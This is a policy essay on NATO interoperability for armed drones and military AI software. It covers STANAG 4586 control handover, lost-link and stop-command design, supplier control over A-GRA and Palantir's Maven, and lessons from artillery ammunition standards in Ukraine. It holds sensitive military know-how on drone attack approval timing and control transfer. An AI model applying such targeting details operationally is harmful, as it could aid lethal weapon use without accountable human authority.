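NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017) states that compliance alone "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". The standard does not specify how skilled an operator must be. It also does not contain a plan for letting a unit other than the owner operate the aircraft or its payload, though levels 3 to 5 assume that one exists. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*, a trade page about a compliant ground station, is more optimistic and presents compliance as what allows allies to share drone data in real time.

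The agreement also lets nations implement it "in whole or in part", so two allies can both have implemented STANAG 4586 and have only level 1 in common. To help commanders find combinations that work, NATO's *Conformance Test Criteria for AEP-84* (2017) makes the standard's custodian responsible for keeping a list of conforming systems. An assessor should ask for each system's entry and check the edition, level and payload. Satisfactory entries for both systems would still not be enough, because NATO assumed that air safety rules would also require certification of the combined system. It expected nations to be able to certify likely combinations in advance.

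The best-known successes in shared control come from within one country's forces. The crew of an American AH-64E Apache helicopter can steer a Gray Eagle drone and its sensors from the cockpit, which corresponds to level 4. In September 2011, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, the US Army showed that one type of ground station could control several types of its drones. These results make shared control technically credible, but one army owned all the aircraft, stations and encryption keys, and its crews worked under one set of rules.

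Multinational trials have produced results mostly at the lower levels. In 2025, the trial Task Force X Baltic used draft STANAG 4817 formats to pass positions and contacts from uncrewed vessels to Mainsail, a NATO tool that looks for unusual behaviour around undersea cables and pipelines. Janes counts this among several firsts in commanding uncrewed vessels. The trial showed that a headquarters can see reports from several kinds of vehicle, which is much easier than letting one nation's operator steer another's vehicle. The REPMUS exercise in Portugal, which ended on 25 September 2026, brought together 300 uncrewed systems and representatives of 36 navies, according to NATO (2026). To judge how far such an exercise can be relied on, readers would need to know how many of those systems were handed from one nation to another while moving, and how many attempts failed.

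### When the drone chooses its own actions

STANAG 4586 already allows some autonomy. Its third edition defines waypoint control, in which an operator sets points on a map and the aircraft flies between them and carries out preset actions. A new controller who receives the route knows roughly what the aircraft will do next.

If Ally A tells its drone to protect the northern sector for ten minutes and lets it decide where to wait and which target to follow, Ally B could predict very little about the drone's next move from its position, speed and battery level. Ally B would need at least four more pieces of information.

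| Information | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Protect the northern sector until 14:10 | Ally B mistakes a deliberate turn for a fault and overrides it |
| Limits | Uncrewed aircraft only, within 5 km of the airfield | Ally B counts on the drone for a target it will refuse |
| Remaining authority | One approved attack, valid until 14:03 | The drone attacks on an approval that Ally B doesn't know about |
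| Reason for a refusal | The camera shows a helicopter | Ally B repeats the order or switches to manual control |

Approvals that are still valid at handover are easy to overlook. Ally A's approvals last two minutes, so Ally B could take over a drone that already has permission to attack. The simplest solution is to cancel every unused approval at handover and have Ally A's officer approve again. This adds at least 20 seconds per target under Ally A's rule, so the allies would do better to hand over between attacks.

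The right response to a refusal depends on its cause. If the battery is too low, Ally B should send another system. If the target is outside the permitted area, only someone with the authority to change the area can resolve the problem. If the camera shows a helicopter, everybody should stop and look. When the message is only "command rejected", the operator can't tell which response is needed, and the natural reaction under time pressure is to press the button again.

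Manufacturers could put all this into vehicle-specific messages today, but each would do it differently and Ally B's operators would have to learn every version. AI might help with the translation. NATO is looking to AI to connect different command-and-control systems into a common picture, possibly faster than standards committees could, according to Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement*. This is more promising for reports than for orders, because an operator may notice a wrongly translated position on a map, but a wrongly translated "abort" takes effect before anyone can check it.

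### Handing the drone to Ally B

Suppose Ally A's antenna is failing while its drone patrols near the airfield. Ally A wants Ally B to steer the drone but will keep the decision to attack, so it has placed one of its officers beside Ally B's console. The sequence below is one possible design, not the message sequence in STANAG 4586. Each step can leave the drone with two controllers or none.

| Step | Possible fault | Result | How it shows | Remedy |
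|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ally B's request names the wrong drone | None for the intended drone, if Ally A releases it | The drone on Ally B's screen is not where Ally A last saw it | Both operators compare identity and position |
| Check of authority | Ally A releases the drone, which then rejects Ally B's expired credentials | None | Both stations report that they have no control | Ally A keeps control until the drone accepts Ally B |
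| Transfer | The drone accepts Ally B but still obeys Ally A | Two | It turns back and forth between two courses | The drone obeys one station at a time |
| Confirmation | The message telling Ally B that it has control gets lost | None in practice | The drone names Ally B as controller but receives no orders | The drone repeats the message and starts its lost-link routine if nobody answers |

Adding more confirmations cannot remove the problem completely. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that two parties cannot be certain they agree over a link that may lose messages, because the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived. If the two stations had to agree between themselves on who was in control, they would have to risk a period with either both or neither station in control.

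Letting the drone keep the decisive record of who controls it is safer. The record lists one station for steering and one person for attack approvals, and it gets a new number at each handover. The drone ignores steering orders that carry an old number, so Ally A's steering orders have no effect even if it wrongly believes for a few seconds after a handover that it is still in control.

An aircraft can crash even after a successful transfer of control. On 25 April 2006, an American border patrol Predator B was flying near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console locked up and the pilot switched control to the console beside it. One lever on that console adjusted the camera when a camera operator used it, but controlled the engine's fuel when a pilot did. The lever was in the position that cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped and the aircraft crashed. Nobody was hurt. The US National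 Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had not followed the checklist, which called for matching the two consoles' controls before the switch.

Both of those consoles belonged to the same ground station. The risk of a mismatch is greater between Ally A and Ally B because they have different stations. Before the drone accepts control from Ally B, its software should compare Ally B's settings with the drone's current state and refuse the transfer if an important setting differs.

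### When the link fails

The drone needs a rule for deciding when it has lost contact with its controller. Suppose the drone flies at 60 metres per second and Ally B's station sends it a short signal every second, but one in ten of these signals is lost at random.

| Missed signals before the drone reacts | Average time between false alarms | Distance flown before it reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.5 minutes | 180 m |
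| 4 | 3 hours | 240 m |
| 5 | 31 hours | 300 m |

Waiting two seconds longer makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, but the drone travels another 120 metres in that time, so five is a sensible setting for a drone on patrol. The calculation assumes that losses are independent. If a hill or an enemy jammer blocks the signal, losses occur together and false alarms will be more frequent.

Once the drone has decided that the link is gone, it can do one of four things.

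| Behaviour | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Return | It clears the area and saves the drone | The route home may cross the helicopter's, and the sector loses its defender |
| Loiter | The link may recover, and others know where the drone is | It uses up the battery and leaves an armed drone overhead |
| Continue | An enemy can't save a target by jamming | Nobody can correct a mistake |
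| Abort and land or crash at a chosen spot | It quickly ends the risk of a wrong attack | It gives up the interception and probably the drone |

Uncrewed aircraft are commonly programmed to return if they lose their control link, but this depends on software that crews rarely use in normal flight. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its programmed procedure, and it flew into restricted airspace around Washington. Operators regained control about half an hour later through a different ground station. The incident supports giving a second station access and testing the return routine in the air.

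Sometimes nobody regains control in time. In September 2009, American controllers lost control of a Reaper drone over northern Afghanistan. The US Air Force sent a crewed aircraft to shoot it down before it left the country's airspace.

At the airfield, what the drone should do if its link fails depends on how far the attack has progressed. Ally A has declared that its officer can stop an attack until 5 seconds before impact. For that to be true, the drone has to break off if the link fails before then. If the link fails in the last 5 seconds, the drone may as well continue, because the officer could not have stopped it anyway. After breaking off, it could loiter for 30 seconds away from the helicopter's route and then fly home.

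The main objection is that an enemy with a jammer could make every interceptor turn away. Ally A could answer this objection by letting the drone finish an approved attack without a link, inside a small area that the commander keeps clear of other aircraft. This would be a form of prior control, and Ally A would have to revise its declaration accordingly.

When one ally hands over a drone to another, it must also hand over the lost-link settings. If Ally B takes over because Ally A's base is under attack, and the settings still name that base as home, the drone will fly straight into the attack the next time it loses its link. Ally B's operator should see the return point, the route and the waiting time before accepting control.

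### Stopping the drone

"Stop" can mean several things. One ally's drone might respond to an abort command by turning away from its target, while a drone from another manufacturer cuts its engine and falls. The difference may not matter much over open sea, but it does over a runway full of people. The allies therefore need separate commands for breaking off an attack, making the weapon safe, landing and ending the flight, and each command must have the same effect on every drone.

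How quickly a stop order takes effect depends on its route. Suppose the officer at Ally B's console notices that the target is the medical helicopter, but only Ally A can recall the drone. The officer needs 2 seconds to react and 6 seconds to explain the problem over the direct line. Ally A's officer needs 2 seconds to act, and the order takes 1 second to reach the drone, for a total of 11 seconds. The order must arrive at least 5 seconds before impact, so the first officer must notice the mistake at least 16 seconds before impact. If the drone and the helicopter approach each other head-on at 60 metres per second each, they are 1,920 metres apart at that point.

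With a stop button at Ally B's console, the same officer would need 3 seconds instead of 11. The mistake could then be discovered as late as 8 seconds before impact, at a distance of 960 metres, and the officer could still stop the attack. If the allies' rules of engagement allow it, the drone should therefore accept attack approvals from only one person but stop orders from any of several people. The drawback is that a nervous officer can call off a justified interception. An enemy could do the same with a forged stop order, so the drone has to verify who sent each one.

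A stop order must also hold when an earlier attack order arrives after it. Suppose Ally A's officer approves an attack, but a relay delays the order. Four seconds after approving it, the officer changes their mind and sends a stop by a faster route. The stop arrives first, and a drone that obeys whichever order arrived last will attack when the old order comes in. To prevent this, the drone should discard any attack order issued before the stop. It can compare the times the two orders were issued if the stations' clocks agree, and the third-edition draft of STANAG 4586 includes a method of synchronising clocks to within 10 milliseconds.

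The officer also needs to know whether the stop has worked. The draft allows both a protocol that confirms delivery and a faster one that does not guarantee it, but even confirmed delivery shows only that the message arrived. The console should display "stopped" only after the drone has reported that it has turned away and that its weapon is safe. If no report comes within a second or two, the officer still has a little time to warn the helicopter's pilot.

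The stop should then stay in force through any later handover until someone with authority over attacks lifts it. Ally B can check all of this when it first connects to the drone, but the next software update from Ally A's manufacturer could change how the drone responds.

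## Checking who controls the shared software

A manufacturer that can update a drone keeps some control over it after the sale. When several allies run the same software, that control extends to all of them. If the three allies at the airfield replaced their separate programs with one product from a company in Ally B's country, "hostile" would mean the same thing on every screen, source records would be kept through every relay, and any console could send a stop order. But if the company then lowered the software's threshold for recommending an attack from 80% to 70%, the change would apply to Ally A and Ally C too. They might first notice it when their officers began to see more recommendations.

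ECFR expects this problem across NATO because whoever defines the common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. How much control this gives them depends on the product. Two American products are already in use: an Air Force standard for drone software and the Maven system in NATO's headquarters.

### The American architecture for drones

ECFR describes the Government Reference Architecture as open-source software for operating and integrating drones. The US Air Force uses that name for several architectures, which are templates for dividing a system into parts and connecting them. The one for drones, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), is mainly a standard. In *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, Liu and Noble (2026), who lead the Air Force group that looks after A-GRA, call it a "platform agnostic messaging standard" that the government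 owns.

The US Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) explains that A-GRA divides a drone's software into two parts. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, which performs the basic flying. Another company can supply the mission autonomy, which handles tactics. Because both parts follow the same message standard, the Air Force can replace one without replacing the other. STANAG 4586 connects an aircraft to its control station, while A-GRA also connects the aircraft to the software that makes its tactical decisions.

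The Air Force has shown that this works on its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, describes a flight in which an Anduril jet began under Shield AI's Hivemind software and switched to Anduril's own software in the air.

The Air Force sees it as an advantage that new mission software does not affect a drone's airworthiness, since the flight software stays the same. But the new software may change how the drone chooses its targets. The software that matters most for human control is therefore the easiest to change, and an ally cannot tell from an airworthiness certificate which version is on board.

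### Which parts are open

Developers at two European drone manufacturers told ECFR in interviews in May and July 2026 that they had not been shown the source code for substantial parts of the architecture. ECFR adds that the Air Force still manages integration, updates and distribution, and that some elements fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American export rules for military goods and know-how.

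Some of this is now out of date. On 28 July 2026 the Air Force published A-GRA and a companion standard for sensors and other mission systems, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. In June, Liu and Noble had listed two items for A-GRA's public release: the interface document and a test harness, which developers can use to check their products against the standard. They did not list the reference implementation, which is working software built to the standard, so the manufacturers' complaint about code may still be justified.

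Access to other parts varies. The US Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) is a complete public set of documents for mission-level command messages, with example software still to come. The US Air Force's *Terrestrial Government Reference Architecture (T-GRA)*, for ground systems such as mission planning, was not yet available in May. For restricted documents, the Air Force Materiel Command's *ARSENL Access Instructions* require a US government sponsor to confirm that the applicant may receive ITAR material.

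| Part | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|
| A-GRA standard | Anyone, since 28 July 2026 |
| Standard for command messages | Anyone |
| Reference implementation of A-GRA | Unclear |
| Standard for ground systems | Not public in May 2026; release in planning in June |
| Restricted documents | Applicants with a US sponsor who qualify for ITAR material |
| Mission software such as Hivemind | Customers, on the supplier's terms |

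A European company can now write mission software for A-GRA without seeing any American code, but a European government that buys American mission software still has no right to inspect it unless the contract grants one. ECFR's point about custody is also still valid, because the Air Force decides what goes into the next version of A-GRA. It was already working towards version 6.0 in June, and an ally that builds to an older version may have to update or lose compatibility.

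The July release also narrows the export problem, because ITAR does not generally control information that a US agency has approved for unlimited public release. Using the published documents should not by itself bring a European drone under American export rules, but installing American mission software could, and help from American engineers can require a licence. An assessor should ask the manufacturer for a list of the controlled parts rather than ask whether the drone is "ITAR-free".

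### Storm Shadow's mission data

Export rules can affect where an ally sells a weapon and how it uses it. Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile that the French call SCALP. According to ECFR, Ukraine could not at first fire it at targets inside internationally recognised Russian territory, because the mission-planning software and data fell under US export rules (ITAR) and using them required Washington's approval.

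ECFR cites no licence or other document for this, and the governments involved also had political reasons for caution, so it is hard to tell how much the export rules alone affected the outcome. Even so, an inspector who looked only at the missile's hardware could have missed its dependence on American planning data.

The same could happen at the airfield. Suppose Ally A built its own drone, but the drone recognises targets with an image library that a company in Ally B's country updates every month. Ally B could restrict the drone's use without disabling it, by stopping the updates. The drone would then gradually get worse at recognising new types of target.

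### What the Dutch received

The Netherlands is a test of how much a partner gets when it joins an American programme early. In October 2025 it signed a letter of intent on collaborative combat aircraft. State Secretary Gijs Tuinman said this unlocked "total access", according to Breaking Defense's *Netherlands joins US for drone wingmen development* (2025). The US Air Force's *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development* described a partnership "to acquire prototype" aircraft.

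The terms looked more modest by April 2026, when Tuinman's successor, Boswijk, answered questions from the lower house of parliament. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), Boswijk explained that the Dutch had expected to buy two test aircraft, but the Americans asked instead for a contribution equal to the price of two and would own all the aircraft. In return, the ministry and two Dutch research institutes would receive test data and analyses. Boswijk had put the cost at 50 to 100 million euros, though the ministry's current reporting band is 50 to 250 million.

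Members of parliament asked whether the United States could restrict, suspend or withdraw that access, and who would own analyses that the institutes made from American data. Boswijk left both questions to a later arrangement. The government thus planned to commit the money before settling either question, which would reduce its bargaining power. It could still leave the programme, but would have to pay cancellation costs.

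Boswijk said the agreement would not lock the Netherlands in, because the country was buying knowledge rather than equipment and because the architecture is open. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), the state secretary added that the Dutch could develop software to Dutch or European standards. The published A-GRA documents make that technically plausible. If the Netherlands later buys American aircraft, it will also need permission to install that software on them.

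### Maven in NATO's headquarters

The Maven Smart System is a finished product, so NATO could introduce it much faster than a new standard. NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase from Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining the requirement, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The allies agreed to buy it without competitive bidding. Nine NATO nations were already using Maven, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*.

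NATO did not disclose the price of Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The American contract gives some idea of the possible scale, though it covers a much larger user. Its ceiling is almost 1.3 billion dollars through 2029, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*.

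Maven combines intelligence from many sources, helps staff find targets and plan operations, and gives commanders a common picture. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that Maven met all the requirements of NATO's operational command on 22 June 2026. It has security approval to run on NATO's classified network, and NATO intends to extend it to all the headquarters under that command.

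Control over the system is divided. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that Col. Arnel David, the American officer who directs the programme, calls the system "NATO sovereign-owned", with NATO's data on NATO's servers. It can run AI models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. Military users had built about 50 applications on it by June, and David expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of 2026. NATO can therefore change models and add functions.

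NATO has less freedom with the underlying software. Palantir's engineers supply the software and system models, according to AFCEA, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the company's description of Maven as "powered by the Palantir Platform". NATO's announcements do not say who approves a new version of that platform, whether NATO may read its code, or how long the system would work without Palantir. Keeping the data on NATO's own servers makes it harder for an outsider to cut off access, but NATO might not be able to repair the software on its own.

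The software's settings matter because Maven may come to do more than display information. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where a person only approves the target and the software completes the connection from sensor to weapon. David's team wants to build a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain". An ally that connects a gun to such a network would need to know who can remove an approval step.

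NATO should watch the software's users as well as its supplier. An officer in a headquarters could write an application that ranks targets, and colleagues from other countries could begin to rely on it before their governments had heard of it. NATO should know who wrote and who approved each application that affects targeting.

Some allies are looking for alternatives to Palantir's products. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for one within two years, AFCEA reports, and France has tested its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. Gen. Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly".

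### Buying one product for everyone

The case for American software now is that it exists and works with equipment allies already own. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), Boswijk judged the American drone programme significantly further advanced than the European ones. The American programme could also work with the Dutch F-35s, which the ministry said the European alternatives could not. Even ECFR accepts that no ally outside Ukraine has digitally integrated its forces on the American scale.

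Waiting for a European product could also be dangerous. If the airfield needs a common air picture this winter, a product that arrives in 2032 will come too late, and three disconnected systems could endanger the helicopter more than relying on one foreign supplier would.

Allies pay for licences to the shared software and accept that the supplier's government may change its policy. ICDS points out that Europeans assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the principles both sides had agreed, which is less certain now that Washington puts speed first. ECFR notes that Washington temporarily suspended intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine in March 2025. A supplier can also cause problems without breaking its contract if the contract lets it change the product.

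### Connecting national products

Allies can instead keep their own software and agree only on how their systems connect. Liu and Noble estimate that an American interface between aircraft and weapons cuts the time to integrate a weapon from 7.5 years to 1.5 and saves about 22 million dollars. For allies, the greater benefit is that each can inspect and change its own decision software, and that one supplier's withdrawal would not disable everyone's systems.

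The disadvantage of open standards is that they split into different versions. According to Liu and Noble, American programmes have added so many of their own extensions to the command-message standard that they need translators between versions. Ten versions could need 45 two-way translators, one for every pair. If each version translated only to a common core, ten would be enough. The Air Force is now designing such a core, but one country owns all those programmes, and 32 allies would find it harder to limit their extensions.

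Airbus is fitting two American Kratos Valkyrie drones with its own mission system, MARS, and planned to fly them later in 2026 (Airbus, 2026). This could give Germany a European system for tactical decisions without waiting for a new European aircraft. Airbus calls the mission system "sovereign", but American export rules might still apply to the airframe, so the term may not fit the whole drone.

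### Giving the code to a multinational body

ECFR prefers a common architecture whose code every participating government can read, with an independent multinational authority to certify, manage and distribute it. Of the four remedies, only this one would both let all allies inspect the same software and prevent any single government from withdrawing it.

Its model is Linux, an operating system that many companies use and adapt but none controls. The Linux Foundation mainly provides money and a legal home, though ECFR credits it with maintaining and certifying the core. A community of maintainers decides what goes into the software. The licence protects users more than the foundation does, because it lets anyone keep and change a copy. In October 2024 the project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers to comply with sanctions, but they could still keep their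 copies of the code.

For a multinational authority to be neutral in practice, each government should therefore have a permanent right to use and modify its copy of the software, even if it falls out with the country that hosts the authority. The United States would have to give up some control over code it paid for, and it has little reason to do so while allies are buying the software anyway.

ECFR gives no budget for the authority, which would need engineers, laboratories and secure facilities. Giving more people access to the code would also give an opponent more chances to steal it. If every change required consensus, an urgent security fix could wait for months. The governments could let the authority issue such fixes without a vote, and keep their vote for changes to how the software selects or ranks targets.

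### Building a separate European system

ECFR wants the EU to build its own architecture with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine if Washington refuses. ICDS likewise argues that European allies must be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States, and should build an entire European AI ecosystem. The argument is strongest for a war in which American forces are absent or busy elsewhere, because that is when Europe would need its own command system to keep working.

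ECFR concedes that the cost would be high but gives no figure. European countries would also have to agree on who leads. The Dutch member of parliament Jagtenberg said in a question to Boswijk that the Franco-German-Spanish fighter programme had all but collapsed. A European system could leave a small country as dependent on France or Germany as it now is on the United States. Unless all American forces left Europe, the allies would still need an interface between the two systems.

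Connecting national products looks like the best default for weapons, because each ally stays in charge of the software that makes its tactical decisions. The case for a shared product is stronger in headquarters, where staff from many countries need the same picture and Maven is already running. NATO can use Maven and still prepare to leave it, provided it can export its data, applications and records in a form that another system can read.

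### What an approving nation should ask

Whichever remedy the allies choose, a government should get answers to five questions before its forces depend on someone else's software. A supplier can truthfully answer yes to all five and still leave the government with little control, so the government needs evidence for each answer.

| Question | Evidence to request | How a "yes" can mislead |
|---|---|---|
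| Can the nation inspect the software? | The code that selects and ranks targets, and proof that the installed program comes from it | The supplier shows only the interface documents |
| Can it configure the software? | A list of settings, with the people who can change each one | The supplier can change them back remotely |
| Can it refuse an update? | A promise to support the old version for a fixed period | The old version runs but can no longer join the network |
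| Can it keep running if support ends? | A trial with the supplier disconnected | The program starts, but its licence or mission data soon expires |
| Can it obtain the logs? | Complete records from an exercise, in a readable format | The supplier provides a summary |

The right to refuse an update is the hardest to use. Suppose Ally A wants to reject a version that sets the threshold for recommending attacks at 70%, but that version also fixes a security hole. Ally A must either accept the threshold or leave the hole open. The contract should require the supplier to deliver security fixes separately from changes in behaviour. Even then, if Ally A installed only the security fix, the allies would be running different versions and would have to test them together again.

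The trial without support should last long enough to show whether licences, encryption keys, maps and target libraries need renewal, and whether the nation's own technicians can repair a fault. Thirty days would be enough. The trial could take place during an exercise, when a failure would not be dangerous.

The answers can also differ between NATO and its members. NATO's agency bought Maven, so NATO may be able to change a setting or read a log when an individual ally cannot. If Ally A's drone hit the helicopter after a recommendation from a NATO headquarters, Ally A's investigators would need to see which data, model, application and settings had produced the recommendation. The headquarters might hold these records and still refuse to release another ally's intelligence. Ally A cannot rely on Palantir's contract with NATO for access, so it needs an agreement with its allies before its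 drone joins the network.

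## Choosing the kind of agreement: what NATO's standards have achieved

Ally A could seek that access through a NATO standard, a clause in a purchase contract or a deal among the three governments at the airfield. NATO's members have tried similar routes for ammunition. Under the same voluntary system, they made rifle cartridges easy to share, but artillery rounds remained hard to share.

In European Security & Defence, Osman Tasman, a former NATO adviser on land armaments, lists what allies have to standardise before one can rely on another's ammunition. The round must fit the gun, fire safely from it, land where the gunner expects, have the expected effect, and be safe to store and transport. NATO's standards cover all of this for the common 7.62 mm rifle cartridge. For some other munitions they cover only the fit, and some munitions have no standard of their own.

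### Small-arms ammunition

NATO began work on common cartridges in the 1950s, after Allied armies fought the Second World War with weapons and ammunition that didn't match. Today, a country sends samples of a cartridge design to one of two regional test centres, in Britain and the United States, or tests them at a national facility that NATO certifies and monitors. All the testers follow the same manual. According to a 2007 presentation to NDIA, an American defence industry association, such manuals specify the test methods and equipment, the sample sizes, and the criteria for accepting or rejecting a design. A British and an American tester should therefore reach the same verdict on the same cartridges.

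If a design passes, NATO gives it a design number and declares it interchangeable. Its crates carry a NATO symbol, so a soldier can recognise usable ammunition without knowing anything about the factory. But a factory can later depart from the qualified design, for instance by changing its powder, so NATO also tests a production sample every year and whenever production resumes after a break.

Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to qualify their designs, because a group of nations that buys large amounts of ammunition together through NATO's procurement agency accepts only qualified designs for standard small arms. Euromaidan Press (2024), citing Reuters, writes that NATO "enforces" its small-arms standards, which is a little too strong. A manufacturer that skips qualification breaks no NATO rule, countries can skip it for ammunition they don't intend to share, and some countries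 occasionally fail to comply.

### Artillery and tank ammunition

NATO has no such certificate for 155 mm artillery. Tasman gives cost as the main reason, along with the difficulty of repeating results in open-air tests and of choosing a reference weapon. A reference weapon reduces the number of tests needed, because checking 20 cartridges and 20 rifles against one agreed reference takes 40 tests, while trying every cartridge in every rifle takes 400.

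An artillery round is worse still, because gunners assemble it from a projectile, a fuze, a propelling charge and a primer. NATO staff looked at only five of the main producing countries and found more than 60,000 theoretical combinations. Some invented numbers show how quickly they add up:

*10 guns × 15 projectiles × 10 fuzes × 8 charges × 5 primers = 60,000*

One new fuze would add another 6,000 combinations. A test range that tried one a day would need 164 years for the first 60,000. Many are obviously pointless, such as a long-range shell in an old short-range gun, but for many others nobody knows whether they work without firing them.

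Each country therefore tests only the combinations it buys and reports the results to NATO, which compiles them in AOP-29 under STANAG 4425. NATO does not certify the results, so each government decides how far to trust them, and many repeat the tests even when another ally has reported a success. The compilation was also out of date when Tasman wrote, with no data on systems fielded after the mid-1990s. He expected a digital version, which NATO would keep updating, to appear before the end of 2025.

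It is unclear whether that version appeared. In October 2024 a NATO official said the artillery firing tables, which gunners use to aim a particular shell and charge, were close to complete "for the first time since the Cold War", according to Deccan Herald's *NATO to make fresh push for common arms standards*. When NATO announced its new munitions projects in July 2026, it mentioned neither the tables nor the digital record. An assessor should ask for the latest edition and check the dates of the tests in it.

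NATO can keep a compatibility record current when the products are fewer and simpler. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's catalogue lists fuel interchangeability tables dated March 2025, the fifth version under a 2017 agreement. Some allies want exceptions even for fuel. In October 2025, for example, the Czech Ministry of Defence accepted NATO's minimum rules for monitoring fuel quality "with reservations".

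NATO once had agreements on ammunition for 105 mm and 120 mm tank guns that covered the fit and basic test parameters, but it cancelled them more than a decade ago. They had become obsolete, and some countries thought they hindered innovation. People will make the same objection to AI standards, and it is partly right, since a standard that fixes the shape of a cartridge also rules out a better shape. But after the invasion of Ukraine, NATO began studying how to update the cancelled agreements.

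### What Ukrainian gunners found

The war in Ukraine tested NATO's artillery standards harder than any exercise had. Maj. Eric Johnson, an American artillery officer who advised on support for Ukraine, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Ukrainian forces operate 17 types of 155 mm howitzer and nearly 50 models of high-explosive shell. When the first deliveries arrived, gunners sent photographs of the parts to national and NATO headquarters and asked whether they could fire a particular projectile with a particular charge. If no country had tested the combination and the experts couldn't make an approximate judgement, the gunners got no answer.

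Johnson describes two failures in which every part met its standard. In one, an American device for setting fuzes could not set an ally's fuze. Both items complied with the relevant agreement, which standardised the fuze codes, message formats, signal sensitivity and power levels. But the manufacturer had never added that type of fuze to the device's software, so the device did not recognise it. A software update fixed the problem.

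The other failure was more dangerous. The American M107 shell dates from 1958, and newer propellants can push it harder than it can withstand. One modern American charge comes in canisters of five increments, but crews can safely fire an M107 with no more than four. The shell and the charge each comply with NATO's standards, so an inspector checking each separately would find nothing wrong. Johnson reports many recorded cases of damaged equipment, and some crew deaths, from unsafe combinations in Ukraine.

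Even with a safe combination, shells can land 50 or 60 metres off target if the crew doesn't enter their specifications, artillery experts told Reuters. When firing tables are missing, Ukraine's fire-control software, Kropyva, uses two or three test shots at maximum range to predict the settings for nearer targets. Those predictions hold only for the conditions of the test shots, including the wind, the temperature and the wear on the barrel. During the war, Ukrainian forces also drew up their own table of known combinations and whether they are safe, the kind of record that NATO had allowed to lapse. Tasman thinks they now arguably have the best information on how NATO's ammunition works together.

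Reports conflict on whether the shells fit the guns. According to AFP's *NATO in push for common military equipment standards* (2024), a Ukrainian diplomat said in 2023 that a Dutch shell did not fit a German gun, a problem since resolved. But Reuters reported that all the 155 mm rounds could be used in all the howitzers. Warranties may explain some of the confusion, because they often permit only certain brands of ammunition, even if others would fit the gun. Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, thought some of this was deliberate. Ostiller (2023) quotes him as saying that a country whose round fits only its own gun can "force the users to buy your ammunition".

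### Agreements among a few allies

Five countries had already tried to go further than the whole alliance. In 2009 the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy signed the Joint Ballistics Memorandum of Understanding, which aims to "maximize the potential" for interchangeable 155 mm guns and ammunition. Its best-known common features are a barrel 52 times as long as its bore and a 23-litre chamber for the propelling charge. In two guns with the same chamber, the same charge should produce a similar pressure and fire the same shell at a similar speed.

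The memorandum has influenced buyers outside the five. When the European Union explored the market for 155 mm rounds, it asked manufacturers across the Union and Norway whether they complied with it. It asked separately whether the rounds were qualified, so compliance did not count as proof of testing. Ukraine's experience supports asking separately. The memorandum made parts from different countries more likely to work together, but Johnson finds that it does not ensure accurate fire.

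In July 2026 Canada, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Norway, Slovakia, Sweden and Turkey agreed to develop a prototype 155 mm round that would be fully interchangeable across NATO. None of the nine signed the 2009 memorandum. Small groups can evidently agree when the whole alliance cannot, but each new group may produce its own version. NATO will have one more type of shell if the nine design a round that the five big producers don't make.

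### Accepting another ally's evidence

A shared standard saves little work if every government repeats the tests. In early 2023 researchers surveyed three of the eight multinational battlegroups on NATO's eastern flank. The battlegroups' leaders believed national policies prevented them from exchanging ammunition, according to NATO Review's *Turning standard ammunition into sharable ammunition* (2023). Nielsen, who summarised the findings, calls the main obstacle procedural rather than technical. Even if a tank round meets the NATO standard and the tank's gun was designed for it, national policy often requires a long qualification process before a crew may fire it.

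The survey also found that soldiers avoided exchanging ammunition even where national rules allowed it, because they thought the rules forbade it. More senior staff assumed that the restrictions would no longer apply in a war, which was almost always wrong. Commanders who plan to connect their drones and radars in wartime could make the same mistake. The peacetime limits still apply once fighting starts, unless a government has written a wartime exception into its approval.

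Allies do accept each other's work in some areas. Under STANAG 4107, a government that buys from a foreign factory can ask the factory's government to inspect the work. Suppose Ally A buys parts from a company in Ally C. Ally A names the risks that worry it, and Ally C's inspectors check those parts of the process and report back, so Ally A doesn't have to send its own people. The supplier remains responsible for the product, and Ally A still decides whether the product suits its needs. One of NATO's quality publications covers how a software supplier plans its work, tests it and controls changes. An inspector could use it to check whether the maker of Ally C's radar keeps proper version records, but not to measure how often the radar mistakes a helicopter for a drone.

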